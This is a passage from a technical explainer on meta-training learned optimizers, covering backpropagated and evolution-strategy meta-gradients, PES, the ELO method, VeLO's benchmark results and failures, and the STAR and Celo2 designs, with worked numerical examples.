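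Moudgil and colleagues instead meta-trained Celo2 on the average loss and left the learning rate to a hand-written schedule, which lowers it late in training. On an image transformer trained for 50,000 steps, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. This shows that meta-training on the average loss need not worsen the final loss when the schedule is separate. The two optimizers differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that the average is the better meta-loss.

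One can also choose which data to measure the loss on. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one optimizer to reduce the optimizee's loss on training data and another to reduce the optimizee's loss on held-out data. The first lowered the training loss faster than tuned hand-designed rules, but the networks it trained overfitted and did poorly on test data. The second reached a lower test loss than the hand-designed rules.

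### Backpropagation through the whole run

The direct way to get the meta-gradient is to treat the entire inner loop as one long calculation that starts from $\phi$ and ends in the meta-loss. The program records every step and then works backward through them with backpropagation, the chain-rule method that also computes ordinary gradients. For gradient descent with learning rate $\phi$, the 2018 paper derives the meta-gradient of the final loss:

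$$\frac{d\ell(\theta_T)}{d\phi} = -\,g_T^{\top} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \left( \prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1} (I - \phi H_j) \right) g_i$$

Here $\theta_T$ denotes the parameters after $T$ steps, $g_i$ is the gradient at step $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H_j$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature at step $j$. Each term of the sum accounts for the effect of $\phi$ on one step. A small increase in $\phi$ shifts the parameters at step $i$ in the direction $-g_i$, and every later step multiplies that shift by $I - \phi H_j$. The dot product of the total shift with the last gradient, $g_T$, gives the change in the loss.

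In the example, the curvature is always 1. Each of the 100 terms equals $(1-\phi)^{99}$, and the last gradient is $(1-\phi)^{100}$, so the meta-gradient is

$$-100\,(1-\phi)^{199}$$

The meta-gradient is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$ at $\phi = 1.9$ and about $2 \times 10^{10}$ at $\phi = 2.1$. With an outer learning rate of 0.1, one update would move $\phi$ by less than a hundred-millionth at 1.9 and by nearly two billion at 2.1. The meta-gradient explodes because $|1-\phi|$ exceeds 1 when $\phi$ is above 2, so each inner step enlarges errors instead of shrinking them. The meta-gradient of the average loss also explodes, reaching almost a billion at $\phi = 2.1$.

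For a neural optimizer, the derivative of one complete update, including the optimizer state, replaces $I - \phi H_j$. If the product of these derivatives keeps growing in any direction, the meta-gradient also grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Clipping can cap the size of an exploding meta-gradient, but the meta-gradient may still be useless. Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness fixed. The runs began alike but produced very different networks. In another example, a loss curve has two minima, and the amount of momentum determines where the parameter settles. As the run gets longer, the final loss, plotted against momentum, develops near-vertical jumps. The exact slope at one point then describes the meta-loss only over a range much smaller than a useful outer step. In *Gradients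 are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trace failures in physics simulations and recurrent networks to the same cause, chaos in a system that repeatedly applies a function to its own output.

Even a well-behaved run can give misleading derivatives. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) covers algorithms that converge steadily while the error of their derivatives grows at first. The one-parameter example behaves this way when $\phi = 0.1$. The parameter approaches 0 whatever the exact value of $\phi$, so its derivative with respect to $\phi$ should also approach 0. But the derivative goes from −1 after one step to −3.9 after ten, and takes 100 steps to shrink to −0.003.

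Memory is another obstacle, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every step. If an optimizee has a million parameters and the optimizer keeps four averages for each, one step's state takes 20 megabytes at four bytes per number, and 10,000 steps take 200 gigabytes. A program can store fewer states and recompute the rest, but this requires more computation.

### Truncation and short-horizon bias

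For years the standard remedy was truncation. The program cuts the run into windows of $K$ steps, backpropagates only within each window, and changes $\phi$ after each one. It stores $K$ states instead of $T$, and the products have fewer factors. But the meta-gradient leaves out how the updates in one window affect the loss in later windows.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that judging an update rule over too few steps favors learning rates that are far too small. Their model is a ravine with noisy gradients. Lowering the learning rate early makes the loss drop at once as the jitter fades, but slows progress along the ravine floor. Hinton and colleagues warned of the same effect.

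A two-parameter version shows the size of the effect. Let the loss be $a^2/2 + 0.005\,b^2$, where the gradient of $a$ carries random noise with variance 1. At the start, $b = 10$ and the average of $a^2$ is 1, so the expected loss is 1.0, half from each parameter. One schedule uses the learning rate that lowers the next step's expected loss the most. Its rates begin near 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 and keep falling, and the loss quickly drops to about 0.5. Another schedule holds the rate at 1 for 90 steps, then lowers it from 1/2 to 1/11 over the last ten.

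| Schedule | Loss after 90 steps | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best rate for the next step | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| High rate, then decay | 0.58 | 0.12 |

If the meta-loss ended at step 90, meta-training would produce the worse schedule. Wu and colleagues proved that for plain SGD this short-horizon bias vanishes if there is no noise, or if all directions have the same curvature and the same noise. Neither condition holds when people train neural networks on random batches. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on real networks, meta-training with a horizon of 100 steps produced learning rates several orders of magnitude too small.

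Cutting a long run into windows does not fix this. In the 2018 study, Metz and colleagues meta-trained Adam's learning rate for a small digit classifier over runs of 10,000 steps, starting from 0.001, already close to the best value. With short windows, meta-training lowered the rate and worsened the meta-loss. The sum of the truncated meta-gradients tended to point away from the true meta-gradient. Windows of 1,000 steps or more moved the rate in the right direction, but with a neural optimizer, windows that long make the meta-gradients explode again.

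### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) need no derivative of the run at all. The method tries slightly altered versions of the optimizer and compares the results:

1. Draw a random perturbation $\epsilon_i$ of the meta-parameters from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Train the optimizee once with $\phi + \epsilon_i$ and once with $\phi - \epsilon_i$, from the same initial weights and with the same batches.
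3. Multiply the difference between the two meta-losses by $\epsilon_i$.
4. Repeat for $N/2$ pairs, which makes $N$ runs, and combine them:

$$\hat g^{\,\mathrm{ES}} = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N/2} \epsilon_i \big[ L(\phi + \epsilon_i) - L(\phi - \epsilon_i) \big]$$

We can return to the first example, with $\phi = 0.1$, the average loss as meta-loss, and $\sigma = 0.02$. If the perturbation is 0.02, the runs use learning rates of 0.12 and 0.08 and have average losses of 0.0172 and 0.0276. The formula gives −0.26, close to the exact value of −0.25.

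Evolution strategies (ES) give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed meta-loss, $\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[L(\phi + \epsilon)]$, which is the average meta-loss over small random perturbations of $\phi$. Averaging smooths out the near-vertical jumps, so the gradient reflects the trend over a usefully large region around $\phi$. The runs can be on separate machines, and each stores only its current state. ES also works when the meta-loss isn't differentiable, so it can target classification accuracy.

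ES gives noisy estimates and requires a lot of computation. Each pair of runs measures the slope in a single random direction among hundreds or thousands, so a usable estimate takes many pairs. If every run is full length, all of that computation produces only one change to $\phi$. VeLO nevertheless used full-length ES because it made the final loss easy to target and kept communication between machines low. To save time, meta-training began with short runs and moved to longer ones. Raising the maximum from 20,000 steps to 200,000 dramatically improved the optimizer, which had done poorly on long runs.

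In 2018, Metz and colleagues compared backpropagation and ES by applying both to the same smoothed meta-loss. Early in meta-training, the variance of the backpropagated gradient estimate was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of ES, but later it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher. They therefore averaged the two estimates, giving each a weight inversely proportional to its variance. If backpropagation has 100 times the variance of ES, it gets about 1% of the weight.

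They used this estimator, with windows that grew from 50 steps to 10,000, to train a per-parameter MLP to optimize a three-layer convolutional network. On most of 100 new image tasks of the same kind, the MLP beat an Adam baseline tuned over more than 2,000 settings of eight constants, and it was faster in both steps and seconds. The combined estimator did better than either method alone. Fixed windows of 10 or 100 steps produced poor optimizers, and windows of 1,000 gave very uneven results.

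### Persistent evolution strategies

ES can also run in windows, which takes little compute, but it then has the same bias as truncated backpropagation. All the perturbed copies start each window from one shared state, so their losses differ only because of what happens inside that window.

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, remove this bias with a small change. In persistent evolution strategies (PES), every copy keeps its own run going from window to window and remembers the sum of the perturbations it has received:

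1. Start $N$ copies of the inner loop, each with its sum $\xi_i$ set to zero.
2. Draw a new perturbation $\epsilon_i$ for each copy, in opposite pairs, and run the copy for $K$ steps with $\phi + \epsilon_i$.
3. Add $\epsilon_i$ to $\xi_i$.
4. Multiply each copy's loss in this window, $L_i$, by its sum of perturbations, and change $\phi$ using

$$\hat g^{\,\mathrm{PES}} = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_i\, L_i$$

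5. Continue every copy from where it stopped, and go back to the second step.

To see why the sum matters, suppose there are two windows and one meta-parameter. Raising the meta-parameter by one unit would lower the second window's loss by 3 if done during the first window, and raise that loss by 1 if done during the second. The true slope of the second window's loss is therefore −2. Truncated ES perturbs only the second window, so it estimates the slope as +1, which has the wrong sign. In PES, the loss changes by $-3\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$, and PES multiplies this change by $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$. The two perturbations are independent, so the cross terms average to zero, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives an average estimate of $-3 + 1 = -2$.

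PES gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed meta-loss in which each window has its own perturbation. If the meta-loss is quadratic, this is also an unbiased estimate of the true meta-gradient. Both statements assume that $\phi$ stays fixed during the run. In practice, $\phi$ changes after every window, so the copies' states come partly from older versions of the optimizer. The outer learning rate has to be small enough to limit the resulting error.

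The table compares the methods for a run of $T$ steps, windows of $K$ steps and $N$ perturbed copies.

| Method | Inner steps per change of $\phi$ | Storage | What it estimates without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | $T$, forward and backward | $T$ states | The exact meta-gradient |
| Truncated backpropagation | $K$, forward and backward | $K$ states | Effects within one window only |
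| Full-length ES | $N \times T$ | $N$ states | The smoothed meta-gradient |
| Truncated ES | $N \times K$ | $N$ states | Smoothed effects within one window only |
| PES | $N \times K$ | $N$ states and $N$ sums of perturbations | The smoothed meta-gradient, if $\phi$ changes slowly |

The sums add little storage, since a learned optimizer has few weights. Variance is a more serious problem, because the method multiplies each loss in a long run by a sum of many random perturbations. When Vicol and colleagues divided a text of 10,000 characters into more and more windows for a small recurrent network, the variance first fell and then rose in proportion to the number of windows. Adding the backpropagated gradient of the latest window reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023) describes a later method with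 lower variance.

Vicol and colleagues also tested PES on a learned optimizer, with runs of 1,000 steps and windows of only 4 steps, so $\phi$ could change 250 times per run. PES reached a lower meta-loss than truncated ES, and its results varied less between random starts. Celo2 also used PES, with windows of 50 steps and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps.

### ELO: resuming runs where they fail

An unbiased estimator does not help with parts of training that the inner loops never reach. Celo2 drew run lengths on a logarithmic scale, so half of the runs were shorter than about 450 steps, while large models train for tens of thousands. Using longer runs is wasteful because every run starts from random weights, so the outer loop keeps using computation on the early steps long after the optimizer handles them well.

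Efficient Long-hOrizon learning (ELO), the method that Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, starts most runs partway through instead. It adds two mechanisms to PES: a buffer that holds a saved training state, and an expert, a hand-designed optimizer that the learned one imitates at first. One outer step works as follows:

1. With probability 0.8, load the saved state. Otherwise start a new optimizee from random weights.
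2. At every inner step, compute the update of the expert and the update of the learned optimizer, and apply a weighted mixture of the two.
3. Compute a meta-loss that mixes imitation of the expert with the loss on the task.
4. Find where the run made the least progress, and save the state from one 50-step window earlier.
5. Estimate the meta-gradient with PES and change $\phi$.

A difficulty score, $V_n$, determines which state to save. It starts at zero, rises when the loss $\ell_n$ rises, and falls when the loss falls, but never below zero:

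$$V_n = \max\big(0,\; V_{n-1} + \ell_n - \ell_{n-1}\big)$$

If the loss goes 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6, 1.5, the score goes 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3. The hardest point is where the loss reached 1.6. Starting the next run one window before that point lets it pass through the start of the trouble. The buffer also saves the perturbation sums, so the PES estimates stay unbiased under the same assumptions as before. It holds only one state, partly because old states come from outdated versions of the optimizer.

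On its own, the buffer made meta-training unstable. An untrained optimizer that has to continue a long run makes errors that build on one another until the loss diverges, and the PES estimates then consist mostly of noise. The expert prevents this. If $\Delta^{E}$ is the expert's update and $\Delta^{O}$ is the learned optimizer's, the optimizee moves by

$$(1-\rho)\,\Delta^{E} + \rho\,\Delta^{O}$$

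where $\rho$ rises steadily from 0 at the first outer step to 1 at the last. The meta-loss at each inner step shifts in the same way, from imitation to the task loss $\ell$:

$$(1-\rho)\Big[0.7\,\big(1-\cos(\Delta^{E}, \Delta^{O})\big) + 0.3\,\Big|\,\|\Delta^{E}\| - \|\Delta^{O}\|\,\Big|\Big] + \rho\,\ell$$

The cosine is 1 when the two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The second term in the brackets compares only their lengths. Suppose the expert changes two parameters by (0.10, 0) and the learned optimizer by (0.06, 0.08). Both updates have length 0.1 and their cosine is 0.6, so the imitation loss is $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$.

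When Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately, the expert without the buffer produced an optimizer that transferred well to language models but improved too little on long runs. Scoring the direction and length of updates separately worked better than penalizing the squared difference between the updates, and the best weight for direction was 0.7. The best expert was Adam for the per-parameter MLP and Muon for Celo2, probably because Celo2 can orthogonalize a matrix and the MLP cannot.

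The best buffer probability differed between tasks. On a small image task with runs of 10,000 steps, resuming in 10% of cases gave the lowest loss. On a language model with 124 million parameters, 80% was better, and Huang and colleagues chose that value. They made the choice with the MLP optimizer, but they also used the language-model task to compare ELO with Muon, so a narrow win there is weaker evidence than a win on a task that played no part in the choice.

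### ELO against AdamW and Muon

All the learned optimizers were meta-trained on tiny images, with single-layer optimizees of 32 units. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16) classified correctly. ImageNet is a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The curriculum version of the MLP used gradually longer runs and alternated ordinary meta-training with imitation.

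| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.9 | 74.2 |
| MLP, standard meta-training | 65.4 | 31.8 |
| MLP, curriculum and imitation | 72.3 | 67.5 |
| MLP with ELO | 73.9 | 75.2 |
| Celo2, standard meta-training | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.3 | 76.3 |

ELO helped the MLP most. On the transformer, the MLP failed without ELO but beat AdamW with it. On the convolutional network, the MLP did worse than AdamW even with ELO, and Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW by only 0.4 points. The learned optimizers also needed stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) to avoid overfitting, and Huang and colleagues tuned the augmentation separately for each method.

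On language models, Celo2 with ELO beat Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters, though only narrowly at 124 million. At 350 million it matched Muon and clearly beat AdamW. At 1.3 billion it did not beat Muon. The advantage may shrink as models grow, but the largest model also trained on less data for its size, about 8 tokens per parameter compared with about 20 for the smaller models.

Meta-training takes only a few hours on one H100 GPU. Celo2 took 5 hours and 11 minutes without ELO and 6 hours and 25 minutes with it. The MLP took 3 hours and 14 minutes without ELO and 4 hours and 23 minutes with it. Huang and colleagues attribute much of the extra time to moving data around, which should matter less when the training tasks are larger.

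### How new is a rule that began as an imitation?

People often hope that learned optimizers will find update rules that no one has thought of. ELO makes it harder to judge whether they do, because its outer loop at first rewards only agreement with Adam or Muon. The weight on imitation falls gradually, is still 10% nine tenths of the way through, and reaches zero only at the last outer step.

The MLP can easily imitate Adam because Adam is nearly a special case of it. The outer loop can get close to Adam early on and then make small changes, so it is more likely to end with a modified Adam than with an unrelated algorithm.

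Celo2 is close to Muon even before any imitation. Moudgil and colleagues describe a version that differs from Muon only in orthogonalizing the MLP's output instead of the momentum. If the MLP returned one of its momentum inputs unchanged, the result would be Muon, apart from details of how the momentum is computed. In this design, meta-training can improve only the matrix to be orthogonalized, for example by blending momenta over several timescales. A better matrix might explain the small gains over Muon, but most of the algorithm would still be Muon's.

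Imitating an expert during meta-training also makes it harder to interpret a resemblance to that expert. If an optimizer that had never imitated Adam worked like Adam, that would suggest that Adam's mechanisms are good solutions that a search finds by itself. In an optimizer trained with ELO, the resemblance could be left over from the imitation. Learned optimizers do not always resemble Adam. Those in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) differed clearly from SGD and Adam and had more in common with Lion, a rule that uses only the sign of a momentum average.

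The rules that ELO produces can still differ from the expert's, because the task loss dominates by the end of meta-training. Celo2 with ELO reached a better final loss than its expert on the two smallest language models, which shows that their rules differ but not by how much. Measuring the difference would require giving the trained optimizer and its expert the same gradients and comparing their updates.

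## The training tasks, and how well the learned rule works on new ones

The outer loop trains a learned optimizer only on sampled tasks. Meta-generalization is how well the optimizer works on tasks, model sizes and run lengths that were not included in that training.

The one-parameter example shows how the choice of tasks affects the learned rule. Let the loss be $hx^2/2$, where $h$ is the curvature, so that gradient descent with learning rate $\phi$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\phi h$ at each step. If every meta-training task has $h = 1$, the best rate is 1, which reaches the minimum in one step. On a new task with $h = 3$, the same rate multiplies $x$ by −2, so the run diverges. Long meta-training runs on both curvatures would instead lead to a rate of about 0.5, which halves the distance to the minimum at each step on either task. A run with that rate still diverges when $h = 5$.

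A neural network can come to depend on many more such regularities. If every meta-training run starts from random weights or lasts at most 2,000 steps, the meta-gradient does not penalize a rule that works only under those conditions. An early example is the 2016 optimizer, which was meta-trained on networks with sigmoid units and failed on networks with ReLU units.

### Building a task distribution

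Text and images can be collected from the internet, but there is no comparable supply of training tasks. Metz and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates tasks for VeLO. It first picks one of nine model families. Three are fully connected, convolutional and residual image classifiers, and two are kinds of autoencoder, which compress an image and reconstruct it. The other four are vision transformers, recurrent language models, transformer language models, and small learned optimizers that need meta-training of their own.

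The program then draws the details at random. A fully connected classifier has up to four hidden layers of 8 to 128 units and trains on one of five image collections, with pictures 4 to 32 pixels wide and batches of 4 to 512 examples. The program also picks how to set the initial weights and which function each unit applies to its input, which can even be sine or cosine.

The time per step varies by up to four orders of magnitude between tasks, so a few large, slow tasks could use up most of the computation. Metz and colleagues timed about 10,000 tasks, trained a network to predict the time from a task's description, and rejected tasks predicted to take too long. In more than half of the draws, the limit was 20 microseconds per step, which allowed only small image models. Language models were allowed only when the limit was at least 100 microseconds. The resulting distribution covers many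 kinds of model but few sizes, and few of its tasks have as many as 25 million parameters.

### Widening it by augmentation

Task augmentation makes several tasks out of one, much as flipping and cropping make several training pictures out of one. The most important kind rescales the parameters. The program divides the initial weights by a random factor $\tau$, and the network multiplies them by $\tau$ again before using them:

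$$w = \tau\,\theta, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \tau\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is the weight that the network uses and $\theta$ is the number that the optimizer updates. The rescaling leaves the network's initial function unchanged but alters how it responds to training. If $w = 2$, its gradient is 4, and $\tau = 100$, the optimizer receives a parameter of 0.02 with a gradient of 400. Gradient descent changes $\theta$ by $400\,\alpha$ and therefore $w$ by $40{,}000\,\alpha$, which is 10,000 times as much as without the rescaling. Adam's first step changes $\theta$ by $\alpha$ and $w$ by $100\,\alpha$.

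*Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with Adam on a small convolutional network. At a fixed learning rate of 0.0001, the loss curve changes as $\tau$ goes from 0.001 to 100. A rule can cope with every $\tau$ by taking steps in proportion to the size of the parameters. Dividing the parameters by 100 then also divides the step by 100, and $w$ moves as it would have without the rescaling. VeLO has this property partly built in, because it multiplies each update by the norm of the parameter tensor.

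VeLO's task generator rescales the weights all together, tensor by tensor or parameter by parameter, by factors as small as 0.001 or as large as 1,000. It has six other augmentations, such as lowering the numerical precision in 20% of tasks and shrinking the batch in another random 20%. In 5% of tasks, it applies gradients one to eight steps late, as can happen when many machines train a model without waiting for each other.

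### VeLO's results on 83 tasks

VeLO's meta-training in 2022 used 1,000 to 4,000 TPU chips for about four weeks, or about 4,000 TPU-months in total. Moudgil and colleagues' Celo2 paper puts that at roughly ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

Metz and colleagues then tested VeLO on 83 small tasks that a single chip can each finish within an hour. They ran VeLO once per task, without tuning, and counted how many steps Adam needed to reach the same training loss. For Adam, they used the best of 15 learning rates on each task. VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks, more than 4 times faster on about half of them, and more than 16 times faster on 14%. They also compared VeLO with NAdamW, a variant of AdamW with Nesterov momentum, trying 1,000 NAdamW settings per task. VeLO reached a lower loss on more than 85% of the tasks.

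The factor of 4 partly reflects the baseline. The search over Adam's settings covered only the learning rate, while VeLO has a built-in schedule and its loss falls steeply just before the planned end of a run. An optimizer that never lowers its learning rate may need a very long time to match that final drop. However, the NAdamW search included a cosine schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain VeLO's lead. The similarity between the test and training tasks also matters. The 83 test tasks are more conventional than the randomly generated training tasks, but they belong to much the same families and are similar in size.

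VeLO also did well on some tasks further from its meta-training. It matched or beat Adam on five of six larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. Adam used a learning-rate schedule and the best of 20 randomly chosen settings. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO reached a lower loss in 46,000 steps than the tuned baseline did in 184,000.

### Where VeLO failed

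VeLO did worse than standard optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On vision transformers, it matched a heavily tuned Adam at the smaller sizes but did notably worse at 650 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and made less progress per step than an untuned Adafactor, even though VeLO's batches were four times as large.

At 100 million parameters, many of VeLO's language-model runs also diverged because the values inside the network kept growing until they caused numerical errors. A small amount of weight decay fixed this, but it gave users a setting to tune in an optimizer that was meant to have none.

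VeLO also performed worse on long runs. Its meta-training included runs of up to 200,000 steps, and its advantage shrank as runs approached that length. On the crystal task, it was far ahead of the baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but runs planned for 200,000 steps or more ended with a higher loss than shorter VeLO runs.

Extending a finished run also caused trouble, because every meta-training run had started from random weights and stopped at its planned end. Metz and colleagues tried four ways to continue on 620 tasks. Letting the step count run past the planned total gave the worst final loss in 52% of tasks. Resetting the optimizer's memory often made the loss jump and then recover only partly. Keeping the memory and raising the planned total worked best, beating the other three methods in 49% of tasks. The loss also jumped when VeLO continued training a model that another optimizer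 had partly trained, which is a problem for fine-tuning because it always starts from a trained model.

VeLO's meta-training included no reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward by moving to the right. The robot learned to walk with one reinforcement learning method, but earned much less reward than it did with Adam. With another method, it learned only to stand still.

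### An independent test

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads and reached a much less favorable conclusion. The workloads were predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), classifying ImageNet photographs, and predicting properties of molecules (OGBG). They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings, which they chose once and did not tune, and ran each optimizer three times on each workload.

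The speed test gave every optimizer the same maximum time. The target for each workload was the best median result any optimizer had reached after 75% of that time. VeLO needs to know the length of a run in advance, so it was tested with both the full number of steps and 75% of them. The table gives the seconds each optimizer took to reach the targets.

| Workload and target | Adam | VeLO, full length | VeLO, 75% length |
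|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo, training | 3,746 | not reached | 6,088 |
| FastMRI, training | 5,817 | not reached | not reached |
| ImageNet, training | 48,341 | not reached | not reached |
| OGBG, training | 9,277 | 13,215 | not reached |
| Criteo, validation | 7,644 | not reached | not reached |
| FastMRI, validation | not reached | 5,728 | 5,913 |
| ImageNet, validation | not reached | 62,587 | 58,713 |
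| OGBG, validation | not reached | 8,779 | 7,238 |

Adam was clearly better on training targets, but VeLO reached three of the four validation targets, which use held-out data, and Adam reached only one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that being slower helped VeLO. Several of these models overfit, so an optimizer that reduces the training loss less, or takes fewer steps in the same time, can do better on held-out data.

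It may seem odd that an untuned Adam beat VeLO when a tuned Adam had lost to it. Much of the explanation is probably weight decay, which typically raises the training loss and improves results on new data. Metz and colleagues drew their 20 settings from a range that the benchmark's organizers had chosen, and every setting in it had a weight decay of at least 0.01. Rezk and colleagues' Adam had none. Their ImageNet results after a fixed number of steps include a baseline with settings from a hyperparameter search:

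| Optimizer | Training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, default settings | 0.047 | 69.8% |
| VeLO | 0.105 | 72.9% |
| Baseline with searched settings | 0.554 | 77.4% |

VeLO's training loss is far below that of the baseline with searched settings, but more than twice that of default Adam. Either group could therefore have reached the other's conclusion about training loss by choosing the other baseline. The ranking of the three optimizers is reversed for validation accuracy.

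The schedules also differ in timing, but this matters less. The default Adam's learning rate reached its minimum at about 75% of the run, which is where Rezk and colleagues set the targets, while VeLO at full length improved most steeply at the end. Giving VeLO 75% of the length removes most of this disadvantage, but VeLO then still reached only one training target.

The choice of tasks mattered more. Only two of the four workloads were among the six in VeLO's own evaluation, and none resembled VeLO's meta-training as closely as the 83 small tasks did. Four workloads are too few to establish how VeLO does in general, but they show that its large lead on small tasks does not carry over reliably. This weakens the case for using 4,000 TPU-months once to save at least that much compute across everyone's later training runs.

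### Designing for stability

VeLO relied on a wide range of tasks. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, instead looked for designs that stay stable on tasks outside meta-training. They analyzed a noisy quadratic model, in which the loss at step $t$ is

$$\ell_t(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\theta - \xi_t)^{\top} H\, (\theta - \xi_t)$$

The matrix $H$ holds the curvature. The minimum $\xi_t$ moves to a new random place around zero at every step, which imitates the effect of random batches. The optimizer adds a hand-designed term and a learned one:

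$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - (\alpha I + P)\, g_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of ordinary gradient descent, which Harrison and colleagues call the nominal term, and $P$ is a matrix that meta-training adjusts. The gradient is $H(\theta_t - \xi_t)$, so one step amounts to

$$\theta_{t+1} = A\,\theta_t + (I - A)\,\xi_t, \qquad A = I - (\alpha I + P)H$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks $\theta$ along certain directions. If all of them are below 1 in absolute value, the effect of the starting point fades and the run is stable. If one is above 1 in absolute value, the parameters diverge along the corresponding direction, and the meta-gradient usually explodes too.

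Harrison and colleagues prove that no eigenvalue of $A$ exceeds 1 in absolute value if $P$ has real eigenvalues (and can be diagonalized) and all of them satisfy

$$-\alpha \;\le\; \lambda(P) \;\le\; \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)} - \alpha$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ is the steepest curvature. Take one parameter with curvature 4. Without the nominal term, $P$ has to lie between 0 and 0.5. An untrained network's output is close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive. If it amounts to $P = -0.05$, each step multiplies the parameter by 1.2, and the run diverges. A nominal term of 0.1 moves the permitted range to between −0.1 and 0.4, and the same $P$ now multiplies the parameter by 0.8. The range is no wider than before, but zero now lies inside it instead of at its edge.

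The analysis led to several changes in the learned optimizer:

- **A nominal term.** The optimizer adds a hand-designed step to the network's output. The network also controls the size of both parts directly. Otherwise it could reduce the nominal step late in training only by canceling it, and small errors would then matter: with $\alpha = 0.1$, an intended $P$ of −0.1 that comes out as −0.12 is already unstable.
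- **Strong weight decay on the meta-parameters.** This keeps the learned part small, and so away from the upper limit.
- **Preconditioning of the output.** The optimizer rescales its update much as RMSProp and Adam do. In the model, this means multiplying by $H^{-1/2}$, which changes the upper limit to $2/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(H)} - \alpha$. If a new task is 100 times as steep, the first term of the limit shrinks by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

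In the quadratic model, meta-training came close to the best possible result in under 1,000 outer steps with a well-chosen nominal term, but took up to 100 times as long or failed with a poor one. The full optimizer, called STAR, was also stable on real networks. After meta-training on a single fully connected network, it could train a transformer with 175 times as many parameters for 5 times as many steps. VeLO did better than STAR on the 83 tasks, but with vastly more meta-training. The theorem applies only to quadratic losses, while the curvature of a real network's loss changes during training.

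### From μLO to Celo2

Later work combined meta-training that used little compute with more hand-designed structure. In *μLO* (2024), Thérien and colleagues used μP, a set of rules for scaling a network's initial weights and step sizes with its width. μP was designed so that a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also suits a wide one, and μLO uses it so that an update rule learned on narrow networks also suits wide ones.

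Celo, the optimizer in the 2025 paper by Moudgil and colleagues, took 24 GPU-hours to meta-train on a few small tasks. Meta-training first trains a per-parameter MLP as the update rule, then freezes it and trains an LSTM that outputs a single step-size factor for the whole network. Moudgil and colleagues report that Celo beat VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of new tasks. Their main score averages only the middle half of the results, which makes it robust to outliers but can hide occasional failures. Celo did not scale to large models, and its developers later attributed this to the learned step-size schedule.

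Celo2, from February 2026, therefore leaves the step size to the user. The meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four image collections, with the pictures shrunk to 8×8 pixels. At each step, Celo2 updates a weight matrix as follows:

1. Bring the running averages up to date and compute each parameter's normalized inputs, without the time inputs of the older MLP optimizer.
2. Run an MLP with two hidden layers of 8 units for every parameter. It outputs one number, a direction, and no magnitude.
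3. Orthogonalize the resulting matrix, as Muon does with momentum.
4. Divide it by its root mean square, so that a typical entry is about 1.
5. Multiply it by the user's learning rate, subtract it from the weights, and apply weight decay.

AdamW updates the remaining parameters, as is usual with Muon. A simpler version, Celo2-base, uses the MLP for every parameter and leaves out the orthogonalization.

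The fourth step prevents the MLP from controlling the overall size of an update. If all its outputs were a thousand times too large on an unfamiliar model, the update would be the same. This removes one of the main ways a learned optimizer can diverge, but the user has to find the right size for each model by tuning the learning rate. The learned optimizer's best rate was 0.000464 for a language model with 30 million parameters and 0.00002 for one with 1.3 billion. AdamW's best rate fell even more, from about 0.02 to 0.0002.

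Celo2 trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model stably and reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW, while VeLO failed on the same model. Moudgil and colleagues describe this model as a million times larger than the meta-training tasks. Celo2 also matched AdamW on three Atari games, where VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score. However, the comparison with VeLO is uneven because Celo2 used the best of seven learning rates, while VeLO set its own.

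### How much of Celo2 is learned?

Moudgil and colleagues changed one part of Celo2-base at a time and trained the 30-million-parameter language model with each version. The complete version reached a validation loss of 3.812.

| Change to Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |
| 4 hidden units per layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| 32 hidden units per layer | 3.869 |
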